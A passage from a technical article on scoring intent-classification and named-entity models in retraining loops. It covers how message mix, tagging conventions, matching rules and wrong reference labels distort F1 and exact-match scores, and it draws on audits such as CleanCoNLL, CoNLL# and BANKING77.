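The model is the same in every row. If the bank put a chat button on its home page and thousands of visitors typed "hello", the model's F1 could drop from 0.92 to 0.75 and trigger unnecessary retraining.

A change in traffic can also hide a real decline. Suppose the bank starts with 10,000 messages without entities and an F1 of 0.75. The model then gets worse and finds only 800 of the 1,000 names, but in the same month the number of messages without entities falls to 1,000, and F1 rises to 0.86.

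A team can avoid this by reporting two separate rates, recall and the share of entity-free messages in which the model returns something. These stay at 90% and 5% throughout the table. A team that wants a single number can apply the current rates to a fixed mix of messages, such as last quarter's, and calculate F1 from the result. Neither method corrects for the messages themselves becoming harder, but a team would want to see that change.

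Exact match also depends on the mix of messages, though less than F1 does. Larson and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy at 96.9% on listed intents and 40.3% on everything else. At those rates, overall accuracy would be 91.2% if 10% of a company's messages fit no listed intent, and 79.9% if 30% did. A model's accuracy on a company's own traffic can therefore differ from its benchmark score, even if it handles each kind of message equally well in both places.

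### Averages and pass rules

Pooling the counts from all messages can hide a complete failure on one entity type. In the drug-name contest, one of the four types covered substances not approved for human use, such as experimental compounds, and made up 120 of the 685 entities in the test data. A dictionary-based system from the US National Library of Medicine scored zero on this type, but its best run still came third, with a pooled F1 of 0.704 against the winner's 0.715.

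Averaging over types makes such a failure visible, but it can also exaggerate one. In the half of the contest data that came from the DrugBank database, only five of the 303 entities were unapproved substances. The same run had a pooled F1 of 0.869 on this half and a per-type average of 0.644, and those five entities accounted for most of the difference. A team therefore needs the number of examples next to each per-type score, and for a type with only five examples it may be better to read the outputs.

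There are also two ways to calculate the per-type average. One is to take the mean of the types' F1 scores. The other, which Segura-Bedmar and colleagues describe, is to average precision and recall over the types first, then compute F1 from those averages. They report an average of 0.652 for the winning run, whereas the mean of its four F1 scores is 0.636.

A third option is to calculate F1 for each message and average the results, which gives every message the same weight. Suppose one message has a single name, which the model finds, and another has nine, of which it finds three. With no false positives, the F1 scores are 1 and 0.5, and their average is 0.75. The pooled F1 is only 0.57, because nine of the ten names are in the second message.

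This average includes a score for each message, but F1 is undefined when a message contains no entities and the model correctly returns none, because all three counts are zero and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. The scoring program has to substitute a value or skip the message. Suppose a model correctly returns no entities for 800 of 1,000 messages and averages 0.70 on the other 200. Its overall average is 0.94 if the program scores each of the 800 as 1, 0.70 if it skips them, and 0.14 if it scores them as 0. A score of 1 makes the most sense because the model was right, but someone has to check what the program does.

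Pass rules for whole messages can rank results differently from F1. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, count a sentence as wrong if it contains at least one extraction error, and a sentence without entities as right only if the output is empty. They trained a small language model on company filings and tested it on three kinds of text:

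| Test data | Entities per sentence | Entity F1 | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 0.99 | 0.374 | 34.3% |
| Financial news | 1.07 | 0.226 | 58.8% |
| Tweets | 2.06 | 0.267 | about 95% |

The model had a slightly higher F1 on tweets than on news, but it got a far smaller share of the tweet sentences completely right. The tweets had about twice as many entities, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake in each one. On filings, the model got about two thirds of the sentences completely right despite its low F1, most likely because many of them had no entities and it correctly returned nothing.

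If a model gets each entity right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and adds no false ones, a message with five entities has a 77% chance of passing (0.95^5), and a message with ten has a 60% chance. The message with ten entities is eight times as likely to fail as a message with one, although the model is equally good at every entity. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult messages, which would make these pass rates higher, but long messages will still be overrepresented in the failure set.

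The model got most of the entities in those failed messages right. A failed message with five entities has 3.9 correct ones on average. A developer reading the failure set needs to see which entities failed, and the number of failed messages gives little indication of how many mistakes need fixing.

A looser cut-off, such as passing every message with an F1 of at least 0.8, has a different bias. A message passes if the model omits one of five names (F1 of 0.89) but fails if it omits one of two (0.67). With three names, omitting one gives exactly 0.8 and a pass, while getting the boundaries of one wrong gives 0.67 and a fail. The double penalty for boundary errors therefore affects which messages the loop trains on, as well as the final score.

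### Exact match on intents

Exact match on intents doesn't depend on entity boundaries, but like entity F1, it can hide failures on rare classes. Suppose one in 200 messages to the bank reports fraud. A model that misclassifies all of these messages and gets everything else right has an accuracy of 99.5%. A retrained model could also start misclassifying every fraud message and still score higher overall than the previous version. If its accuracy rises by two percentage points on balance questions, which make up 30% of messages, that adds 0.6 points to the total, while the fraud errors subtract at most 0.5.

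Averaging the accuracy of each intent would show the failure. With 30 intents, getting every fraud report wrong and everything else right gives an average of 96.7%. But a sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about five fraud reports, so each one would move that intent's accuracy by 20 points. The bank would have to collect more fraud reports to measure it properly.

Exact match also treats all confusions as equally bad. If a customer asks for recent transactions and the model chooses "balance", the customer sees the wrong screen and asks again. If the model chooses "transfer", the system may start a payment. Suppose that a harmless confusion costs 1 unit and an unwanted payment costs 50. Out of 1,000 messages, one model makes 30 errors, all harmless, and another makes 20, of which five start payments:

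| | Errors | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with only harmless errors | 30 | 97% | 30 |
| Model with five unwanted payments | 20 | 98% | 15 + 250 = 265 |

A gate based on accuracy would choose the model whose errors cost more in total. The costs are guesses, and a company may struggle to agree on them, but in this example the same model remains cheaper as long as an unwanted payment costs more than three times as much as a harmless error. Entity F1 also ignores differences in cost, giving a missed recipient in a payment request the same weight as a missed city in a complaint.

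Some messages have more than one right answer, even with perfect annotators. "How much do I have, and can you send 100 dollars to Ana Silva?" contains two intents. If the reference label is "transfer", exact match gives "balance" a score of 0, the same as an unrelated answer. Suppose that 4% of messages have two intents and the annotators chose one of them at random. A model that always returned one of the valid intents would match the reference on half of these messages on average, so its expected accuracy would be at most 98%. The other half would go into the failure set, and retraining on them would teach the model the annotators' arbitrary choices.

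The team can instead store every acceptable label and count an output as correct if it matches any of them. If the software needs to act on both requests, the model has to return a list of intents, which the team can score with the F1 formula. If the label set has no "out of scope" label, the team should exclude messages that fit none of the labels from the score and report how many there were.

The two scores also reward different behaviour when a model is unsure. Under exact match, a wrong intent and no answer both score 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Under entity F1, a wrong answer lowers the score more than no answer does. A team that retrains one model for both tasks and selects it by both scores will therefore favour a model that guesses intents but leaves out names when unsure, regardless of what its customers would prefer.

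### Malformed tags

Scoring programs often count different entities in the same output, although the calculations so far have assumed that they count the same ones. Many NER models give each word a tag, and the scoring program assembles the entities from the tags. In the common BIO scheme, B marks the beginning of an entity, I marks a word inside it, and O marks a word outside any entity. "Ana Silva" should get the tags B-PER and I-PER, where PER stands for person.

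A model that chooses each tag separately can produce sequences that break these rules, such as an I tag with no B tag before it. The scorer must then decide what the model found. Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos (2021), in *SeqScore*, compare three ways of doing this. One of their examples is "the Russian Duma", where the reference has "Russian" as miscellaneous and "Duma" as an organisation. If a model tags the two names B-MISC and I-ORG, the scorers read this as follows:

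| Treatment of the malformed tag | Entities counted | F1 for this phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new entity, as in the official CoNLL script | Russian (miscellaneous), Duma (organisation) | 1.00 |
| Discard it | Russian (miscellaneous) | 0.67 |
| Merge the words and use the last type, as in the Stanza toolkit | Russian Duma (organisation) | 0.00 |

The same output can thus be perfect or entirely wrong, depending on the scorer.

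Lignos and Kamyab (2020), in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, found this problem by accident when models they had rebuilt from a popular toolkit, NCRF++, kept scoring lower than the original. The models were equally good, but the toolkit's own scorer discarded malformed tags, whereas the external scorer used them to start new entities. They then trained each configuration from ten random starting points and ran both scorers on the same outputs. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, the toolkit's scorer gave a higher F1 by an average of 0.58 points out of 100 under one tagging scheme and 0.52 under another. Over 6,000 evaluations on the development data during training, it gave the higher score every time.

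Some scorers penalize the same tagging mistake twice. Suppose a model has often seen "Jones" as a surname but has never seen "Charity" as a first name, so it tags "Charity Jones" as O and I-PER. A scorer that starts a new entity at I-PER counts "Jones" as a false positive and the missed "Charity Jones" as a false negative. A scorer that discards the tag counts only the false negative.

The average gap fell below 0.02 points for models with a conditional random field, a final layer that takes neighbouring tags into account and so rarely produces malformed sequences. The gap can exceed half a point where training data are scarce. Palen-Michel and colleagues tested two multilingual models on up to ten African languages and found that discarding gave a higher F1 in all 19 comparisons, by 0.61 points on average and by 1.27 for one model on Kinyarwanda. Only four of the differences were statistically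 significant, given how much the scores varied between training runs. They also read 25 malformed sequences in Wolof and Nigerian Pidgin and found that neither method recovered the right answer in 15 of them, so the higher score doesn't show that discarding is more accurate.

A half-point difference between scorers will rarely matter to a company that always uses the same one. But if the training software calculates F1 with its own scorer and the old model's score came from another, a new model can appear to have improved by half a point when nothing has changed. Lignos and Kamyab also found differences of several points early in training, so the problem could be worse for a model trained only briefly on a small set of corrections.

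If the reference file contains a malformed tag, a scorer that discards the tag also deletes the entity, then counts a model's correct prediction of that entity as a false positive. Lignos, Kruse and Rueda (2023), in *Improving NER Research Workflows with SeqScore*, traced malformed tags in a dataset of African languages to a later processing step that had split long sentences in the middle of names. Repairing such files automatically is not always safe. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), which describes a collection of NER datasets, reports 108 automatic corrections and 32 manual ones, and the automatic method would have produced the wrong label in 14 of the 32.

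*Diffusion-MF* (Floquet, Le Roux and Tomeh, 2026) states that its scorer keeps complete entities and ignores malformed fragments. Stating this takes one sentence and lets others reproduce the score. Teams can also avoid the problem by storing each entity's start and end positions in the text instead of a series of tags.

### Matching text or matching positions

Positions cause a separate problem when a language model writes its answer as text. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained eight language models to return each entity with its type and the positions of its first and last characters. On CoNLL-2003, their average F1 was 0.616 when the text, type and positions all had to match. When the researchers ignored the positions, the same outputs scored 0.924. The models had found the names but miscounted the characters, and in 81–90% of these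 cases they were off by no more than three. On GENIA, a biomedical dataset, ignoring the positions raised F1 from 0.348 to 0.771.

If the judge required character positions, it would put many correctly identified names in the failure set because their positions were wrong, and retraining would mostly teach the model to count characters. It is easier to have a program search the message for each name and compute its position.

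Comparing only text and type works if the name occurs only once. In "Jordan is flying to Jordan", the reference contains a person and a location, and a model that labels the first "Jordan" as the location and the second as the person still gets full marks. Zhan and colleagues also tried a format in which the output specifies which occurrence of the name is being labelled. It reached an average F1 of 0.933 on CoNLL-2003, close to the 0.936 they got when the models copied the sentence and put brackets around each name.

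Text matching requires several further decisions, which Zheng and colleagues list in unusual detail. They convert both texts to lower case, merge repeated spaces and remove punctuation at the edges of names, so that trivial differences don't count as errors. If a name appears twice in the reference, the model gets credit for it at most twice. They asked for output in JSON, a data format, and try to repair any that isn't valid. If the repair fails, they count every reference entity as missed. Between 1.4% and 5.4% of outputs were invalid, depending on the test data.

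Each of these rules is reasonable, but each can hide an error. Lowercasing makes the country "US" identical to the pronoun "us". Unreadable output adds one false negative for each name in the message, a smaller penalty than for returning all the names with wrong boundaries. If the message has no names, unreadable output doesn't lower F1, though it might crash software that expects valid JSON.

Language models may also change the text they copy. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), a study of historical documents, reports that the model tended to correct apparent mistakes in the source and change hyphenation. An exact search would have missed some of the returned names, so the researchers allowed one differing character in every five and then applied the lenient type score. This tolerance suits old documents with irregular spelling, but it would be a poor choice for a bank, where one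 wrong letter in a recipient's name can identify someone else.

The matching rule matters most when a company replaces one kind of model with another. Zheng and colleagues scored a tagging model by position and their language models by text, and they warn that the two groups' F1 scores are only roughly comparable. In a retraining gate, the same mismatch could favour the new model only because its matching rule is easier to satisfy. The company can avoid this by converting the tagging model's entities to text and scoring both models by the same rule.

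## Audits of the reference labels

Wrong reference labels produce wrong scores even when the scoring program works correctly. Researchers have audited the labels of several public benchmarks, usually in three steps. First, a program flags suspicious labels, mostly those that differ from a model's predictions. Experts then review the flagged cases and correct the labels where necessary. Finally, the researchers score models on the corrected labels to see how much the old ones distorted the results.

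### Finding suspicious labels

In *Annotation Error Detection*, Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) distinguish incorrect labels from inconsistent ones. A label is incorrect if there is one right answer and the annotator chose another. For example, CoNLL-2003 labels the South African city of Durban as a person. Labels are inconsistent if annotators resolved the same ambiguity differently in similar cases. In one CoNLL-2003 tennis report, "Wimbledon" is labeled as a location in the text and as miscellaneous in the headline, so a model that picks the same type for both will be marked wrong on at least one.

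The simplest way to flag labels that may be wrong is to train a model on part of the dataset, use it to label the rest, and repeat with different parts until every example has a predicted label. A program then flags each label that differs from the prediction. Other methods score each label by how likely it is to be wrong, and the team decides how far down the ranked list to read.

Many flags for label errors are mistaken. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, flagged labels in ten datasets and had five crowd workers check each flagged example. The workers confirmed 51% of the errors on average, but the share was 15% in a set of handwritten digits and 90% in a set of audio clips. Wang and Mueller (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data*, tried 11 ways of ranking CoNLL-2003 test sentences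 by the risk of a wrong label. The best one ranked each sentence by its least plausible label and reached an average precision of 0.40 to 0.44, where a random order would get about 0.05 and a perfect one 1. These scores may slightly understate the method's performance, because Wang and Mueller checked the flags against an early correction of the test set that had missed many errors.

AI agents can also flag suspect labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an agent that checked 1,047 test labels five times each. For 279 labels (26.6%), at least four of the five checks found a problem. Reviewers agreed with the agent in all seven cases they looked at, but that is too few to rule out that a third of the flags were mistaken.

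### CleanCoNLL

Rücker and Akbik (2023) audited the English part of CoNLL-2003 in *CLEANCONLL*. They started from an earlier correction and linked most names to their Wikipedia articles, using links from another dataset built on the same news stories. For example, a link to China's national football team shows that "CHINA" in a match report means the team, not the country. Rules assigned entity types to 4,163 of the 5,595 linked articles, and two experts labelled the other 1,432.

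Rücker and Akbik then used a model to look for remaining errors. They divided the names in the corpus into 20 groups and, for each group, trained the model only on sentences that contained none of that group's names. The model then labelled the sentences that did contain them, so it could not copy the annotators' labels for those names from its training data. The first round produced 1,020 flags, and 521 of them led to a correction. A second round, which checked only entity types, produced 709 flags and 98 corrections. In a third round, which checked entity boundaries, the annotators reviewed 726 sentences and changed 450.

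CleanCoNLL changed 7.0% of the labels in the corpus and 9.4% in the test part, where about one sentence in seven had at least one change. Four NER models were trained on each version of the corpus and scored on the same version. All four had their highest F1 on CleanCoNLL, but part of the gain may come from better training data, since the models also trained on the cleaned labels.

Two experts counted false fails directly by examining 100 supposed errors of one model, FLERT, on each version. They decided whether the model was wrong, the label was wrong, or both answers were defensible.

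| Version of the labels | FLERT's F1 | "Errors" that were correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.939 | 47% |
| Earlier correction (2020) | 0.943 | 31% |
| CleanCoNLL | 0.970 | 6–7% |

With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 47% runs from about 37% to 57%. At 47%, a team that retrained FLERT on its failures using the original labels would have given it wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

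The two annotators who corrected the labels also judged the errors, and both co-wrote the paper. Rücker and Akbik concede that this is "not ideal". The annotators applied their own rules throughout, such as treating airports as organisations. Someone with different rules would probably have found more mistakes in CleanCoNLL, and perhaps fewer in the original.

### Corrections that disagree

Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, provide a partly independent check. They compared three earlier corrections of the CoNLL-2003 test set and resolved the differences by hand. Two of the corrections, CoNLL++ and ReCoNLL, differed on 276 words. Rueda and colleagues chose the CoNLL++ label for 69% of these words, the ReCoNLL label for 27%, and neither for the rest.

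The third, CoNLL-CODAIT, is the 2020 correction that Rücker and Akbik started from. Rueda and colleagues adopted its label in only 5% of the cases where it disagreed with their own, because its makers had also changed the annotation rules. Under the original rules, a country's name is a location even when it refers to the national team. CoNLL-CODAIT and CleanCoNLL label it as an organisation in that case. Both rules are reasonable, but a model's label can match only one of them.

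The finished CoNLL# differs from the original test set in 457 word labels. It differs even more from CleanCoNLL, another careful correction of the same test set, with 622 differences out of about 50,400 labels. A company that audits its own labels needs to write down its labeling rules first, or its experts may replace one arbitrary choice with another.

Rueda and colleagues also ran three models on both test sets. Unlike Rücker and Akbik, they left the training data alone, so the gains come entirely from the test set, where they had also repaired some word and sentence boundaries. The last column gives the share of each model's shortfall from a perfect F1 that disappeared:

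| Model | F1, original | F1, CoNLL# | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R FLERT | 0.936 | 0.960 | 37% |
| ASP-T0-3B | 0.939 | 0.965 | 43% |
| LUKE | 0.944 | 0.971 | 48% |

These shares are close to the 47% that Rücker and Akbik found by reading individual errors, even though different people made the corrections under different rules. The 47% is therefore unlikely to reflect only the CleanCoNLL annotators' preferences.

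Changing a labelling rule only in the test data can create new false fails. CoNLL-2003 contains sports fixtures such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", in which the annotators labelled the second team as a location. The test set has 41 of these, and the training data follow the same pattern. Correcting only the test labels would penalise models for what they had learned in training, so Rueda and colleagues left the labels unchanged.

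### Why better models suffer more

In the CoNLL# table, the best model gained the most from the corrections. This fits the earlier point that false fails make up more of the failure set as a model improves. Their share follows from two error rates. Let *n* be the share of reference labels that are wrong and *e* the share of messages that the model gets wrong. Assume that the two kinds of error are independent, and that when both the label and the model are wrong, they are wrong in different ways. Then:

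false fails = n × (1 − e)

all failures = e + n × (1 − e)

false-fail share = n × (1 − e) ÷ (e + n × (1 − e))

With 5% wrong labels, 1,000 messages give:

| Model's true error rate | True errors | False fails | False-fail share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 35 | 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |

False fails make up about half of the failure set when the model errs as often as the annotators did, and most of it when the model errs less often. A perfect model would score 95%, and its failure set would contain only false fails.

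A retraining loop can therefore work well at first and do harm later. When the model's true error rate is 30%, nine out of ten failures are real and the labels are mostly good training data. Once it falls to 1%, five out of six corrections replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The false-fail share also depends on the dataset. *Joint Learning of Word and Label Embeddings for Sequence Labelling* (2019), a study of models that extract details from spoken requests, examined 120 requests with errors. Wrong reference labels caused only about 8% of the word errors. In one French example, the annotators had labelled the filler "euh" as part of a number, and the model had correctly left it out. Another 17% of the word errors came mostly from inconsistent labels.

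### When a model repeats the label's mistake

The independence assumption fails when a model has learned the annotators' mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 messages, of which 950 have correct reference labels and 50 have wrong ones. Both get 940 of the 950 right. Model A also answers the other 50 correctly, while model B answers 20 correctly and repeats the label's mistake on 30:

| | Model A | Model B |
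|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the judge | 94% | 97% |
| True accuracy | 99% | 96% |
| False fails in the failure set | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

The judge ranks model B higher, although it is worse. Model B's failures also include a smaller share of false fails, but only because 30 potential false fails became false passes, which nobody reviews. A low false-fail share therefore does not prove that the labels are good.

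CoNLL-2003 allows a rough test of the assumption. FLERT falls about 3% short of a perfect score on CleanCoNLL. If that is its true error rate and 9.4% of the test labels are wrong, the formula gives a false-fail share of 75%, but the experts found 47%. Part of the gap may come from cases where the experts accepted both answers, but the more likely explanation is that FLERT had trained on labels with the same systematic mistakes and repeated many of them.

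Northcutt and colleagues found that, on test images with wrong labels, larger image-recognition models matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. The effect was too small to change the ranking on the whole corrected test set. But on ImageNet, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%. A company whose labels are worse than ImageNet's could therefore pick the wrong model if it relies on test accuracy.

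Auditors can reduce the problem by comparing many models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates each model's ability and how the chance of a "correct" answer changes with ability. For question *i* and a model of ability θ, the chance is:

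P = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* and *d* are the chances of matching the label at very low and very high ability. On a hard question with a correct label, the strongest models should succeed, so *d* should be near 1. If the label is wrong, stronger models should match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flag the question if *d* = 0 fits better.

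Among the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 judged those labels by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so a mistake common to strong models could cause a correct label to be flagged and then counted as wrong, inflating the measured precision. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the label, reached 91.5%. More companies could use the simpler method, since many could query ten models but few have 114 to compare.

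Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which rates the quality of other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them. A company could run the same check on its own retrained models by leaving a known set of confirmed label errors uncorrected. A model that starts to reproduce those errors has probably overfitted to the reference labels.

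### Intent labels

Audits of intent labels are less complete. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, examined a set of 10,003 training messages from bank customers, sorted into 77 intents. Their classifier had done unexpectedly badly on some intents, and the labels were part of the reason. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" has the label "card arrival", while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" has "card delivery estimate", and "how many days processing new card?" has "contactless not working".

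Ying and Thomas used two programs to find suspicious labels. One flagged 965 messages using a classifier's predictions. The other looked for pairs of messages with nearly the same meaning but different labels, and flagged 590. Together they flagged 1,428 different messages, or 14% of the data. Both programs flagged 127 of these, but they proposed the same new label for only 80 of the 127.

Nobody confirmed the 1,428 flags by hand, so 14% is not an error rate. If 15% to 90% of them are real errors, the range Northcutt and colleagues found, then 2% to 13% of the labels are wrong. Some flagged pairs may have no wrong label because their intents overlap, in which case the bank should merge or redefine the intents.

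Ying and Thomas report that removing the flagged messages raised a classifier's F1 from 0.878 to 0.920 and its accuracy from 88.2% to 92.4%. They used cross-validation, in which each part of a dataset serves in turn as the test for a model trained on the other parts. The flagged messages were therefore missing from the test data as well as the training data, which made the second test easier.

The classifier made about 1,180 errors on the full dataset and 652 on the 8,575 messages left after the removals, a difference of 528. If 528 of the 1,428 removed messages (37%) were among the original errors, removing them from the test would explain the whole gain in accuracy, even if the model had not improved. This is quite possible, because one of the programs had picked messages because a classifier disagreed with their labels. A fair test would train one model on all the data and another on the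 trimmed data, then score both on the same hand-checked messages.

No comparable audit of CLINC150 seems to exist, though Ying and Thomas name one as a next step. The weather question that Pioneer Agent's developers found shows that the dataset has at least one wrong label, but not the error rate. Checking the labels would be manageable, since the test set of Larson and colleagues has only 900 short messages for 30 intents.

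### Correcting only some of the labels

Developers often find label errors while reading their own model's failures. Correcting only those errors can raise the score but not lower it, as with Pioneer Agent's adjusted score of 99.6%.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal data in text, is a well-documented case. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) argues that missing labels in a public benchmark, PII-Masking-300k, understate the model's F1, and gives scores before and after correction:

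| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, by token | 0.940 | 0.968 |
| Recall, by token | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| F1, by token | 0.960 | 0.974 |
| F1, by whole entity | 0.926 | 0.942 |

The "before" scores already include some corrections, since OpenAI had first used fixed rules to remove labels from placeholders and resolve obvious conflicts. It then had GPT-5.4 review every item that Privacy Filter had detected but that had no label in the benchmark. GPT-5.4 found about 10,000 missing labels, and OpenAI excluded these items from the corrected score. People checked 100 of the decisions and agreed with all of them, so most of the excluded items were probably real personal data.

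OpenAI also tried checking items that the benchmark had labelled but the model had not detected. The reviewer agreed with people only 85% of the time on these items, and OpenAI made no corrections. Leaving the labels unchanged probably lowered the model's score, because some of them were wrong, so the procedure did not favour the model at every step.

But the review could not find personal data that both the benchmark and the model had missed. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 names, of which the annotators labelled 900. A model finds 880 of these and 80 of the 100 unlabelled ones, and returns nothing else:

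| Treatment of the unlabelled names | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 880 | 80 | 20 | 0.946 |
| Leave out the 80 that the model found | 880 | 0 | 20 | 0.989 |
| Label all 100 | 960 | 0 | 40 | 0.980 |

The original labels understate the model's F1, and the one-sided correction overstates it. The corrected score is closer to the true F1 in this example, but the gap would be larger if the model had missed more of the unlabelled names.

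One-sided correction is a bigger problem when a developer compares models. In its announcement, OpenAI claims state-of-the-art performance for Privacy Filter on the benchmark "when corrected" for annotation issues. The review covered only what Privacy Filter had detected. If a competing model found an unlabelled name that Privacy Filter missed, the name would still count as a false positive, so a fair comparison would need the same review of every model's output.

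Relabelling the whole benchmark avoids this problem but can introduce another. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, wrote detailed definitions of 12 kinds of personal data and had GPT-5 Mini use them to relabel two benchmarks without reference to any detector's output. They compared their own Cisco detector with three others. It found the largest share of the labelled items in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and 9 of 14 under the original ones.

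The new labels favour Cisco's detector because it had trained on data relabelled according to the same definitions. For social security numbers in one benchmark, the detector's recall was 0.923 under the new labels and 0.237 under the old, although its outputs were identical. Many of the old labels look indefensible, such as a passport label in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", where nothing suggests a passport. But when two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed labels in that benchmark, their judgements matched Hsu and Berlin's only about 70% of the time. The most convincing evidence for the detector is that it also led most comparisons under labels it had never trained on. Readers can see this only because Hsu and Berlin published both sets of scores.

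In a retraining loop, people read the failures, so they tend to correct only the label errors that lower the model's score. To find the errors that raise it, a team also has to check a random sample of passes, preferably with reviewers who can't see the model's answer. In the earlier example, 30 of model B's 970 passes were false. A random sample of 100 passes would contain about three false ones and have a 96% chance of containing at least one.

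A team that only wants to know how many of its labels are wrong can check a random sample of them. If the true error rate is 5%, about 450 labels are enough to estimate it to within two percentage points, provided the team fixes the sample size in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets reviewers stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough and directs them to the most uncertain groups of labels. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, it typically needed 603 expert checks to reach the same precision, while an older method that also allowed early stopping needed 4,021.

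The damage from wrong labels depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. In the Kenyan data, wrong labels inflated a measure of biodiversity by 65%, and Lin and colleagues point out that mistaking cattle for a lion distorts such a measure far more than confusing two common, closely related species. Ten wrong labels spread over a bank's 30 intents would barely affect retraining, but ten fraud reports labelled "balance" could train the model to miss fraud reports.

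## Comparisons of automatic verdicts with human ones

An automatic verdict can differ from a person's because the matching rule rejects a good answer whose form differs from the reference, or because the reference is wrong. Researchers can test the matching rule alone by keeping only cases with a correct reference, and they can test model-written references by comparing them with human labels. A company needs to know which problem caused the disagreement, because a few lines of code can often fix a matching rule, while bad references need new labels.

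### Exact match on free-text answers

The most detailed comparisons of exact match with human judgments come from question answering. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight language models answer about 4,200 questions about short texts. Two of the researchers then judged all eight answers to 200 of the questions. They dropped 39 questions whose reference answers they found to be wrong, so the remaining 1,288 answers test only the matching rule.

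Their measure was the Pearson correlation with the human verdicts, which is 1 if two sets of verdicts always agree and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Judge | Average correlation with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Word-overlap F1, with a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |

The F1 in this table counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so it is less strict than entity F1. Lowering its cut-off to 0.3 raised the correlation only to 0.45.

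Many of the false fails result from the form of the answer. For one question the reference was "2", and a model answered with a full sentence saying there were two field goals. In other cases the model added a percent sign or the word "years" to a correct number. On a dataset of mostly numerical questions, exact match marked 0.1% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers correct, while the Qwen judge marked 60.6% correct.

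The correlation of 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it is. Llama 3.1 70B had no exact matches on the 161 judged questions, which left its correlation undefined. Yet it matched the reference exactly on 61% of the questions in one full dataset and 34% in another. A random sample would have contained dozens of matches, so the judged questions must have come largely from those without an exact match. Ho and colleagues say only that they kept the original mix of answer types.

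A sample like this leaves out most of the answers that both exact match and people accept, which substantially lowers the correlation. Suppose that people accept 75 of 100 answers and that exact match never passes a wrong one. The correlation is 0.58 if exact match passes 50 of the 75, but only 0.13 if it passes five. The study is therefore better evidence that many answers that fail exact match are right than that exact match is nearly useless overall.

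Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, also found that exact match did badly. They collected human verdicts on four small models' answers to trivia questions, then gave each automatic judge an F1 score for how well it picked out the answers people had accepted. For Llama 8B on 100 questions, exact match landed in the lowest of three groups, which the paper defines elsewhere as an F1 below 0.3. If exact match accepted no wrong answers, an F1 that low would mean it accepted fewer than 18% of the correct ones.

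ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, was in the top group with GPT-5.4 mini when the cut-off was 0.1, but fell to the middle group when it was 0.3. So for short answers, most of the trouble with exact match is its strictness, and a team could fix much of it without a language model, using an ordinary program with a cut-off tuned on some human verdicts.

Few researchers check automatic verdicts against human ones. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automatic judge, but only 14 of those compared its verdicts with people's. The survey covers one research topic and one archive, so the share may differ for intent classification or NER.

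Their main experiment ranked seven measures of a model's confidence by how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, first with human verdicts and then with automatic ones. Weak judges hurt the apparent performance of the best measures most. In one setting, the measure that ranked first under human verdicts had an average rank of 6.4 out of seven under the weak judges. Retraining loops also have to choose a confidence measure, and a product like Pioneer's needs a good one to find uncertain messages to train on. A developer who chose one by exact match on free text could end up with one of the worst.

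Even judges with similar F1 scores often ranked the seven measures differently. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend testing a judge on the decision it will support, as well as on single answers. For a retraining gate, this would mean having people grade the old and new models' answers to the same messages and checking whether their verdicts lead to the same release decision as the automatic verdicts.

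### Closed lists of intents

Most of these problems should disappear when the model picks from a closed list. Ho and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their study because exact match has little difficulty with them. A classifier with 30 intents is similarly easy to score, because it can return only 30 different strings and so can't phrase a correct answer in an unexpected way. If the reference is right and no other intent on the list would also be acceptable, a person will reach the same verdict as the program. For a language model that writes its answer freely, this holds only if the team restricts the output to the list or cleans it up before scoring.

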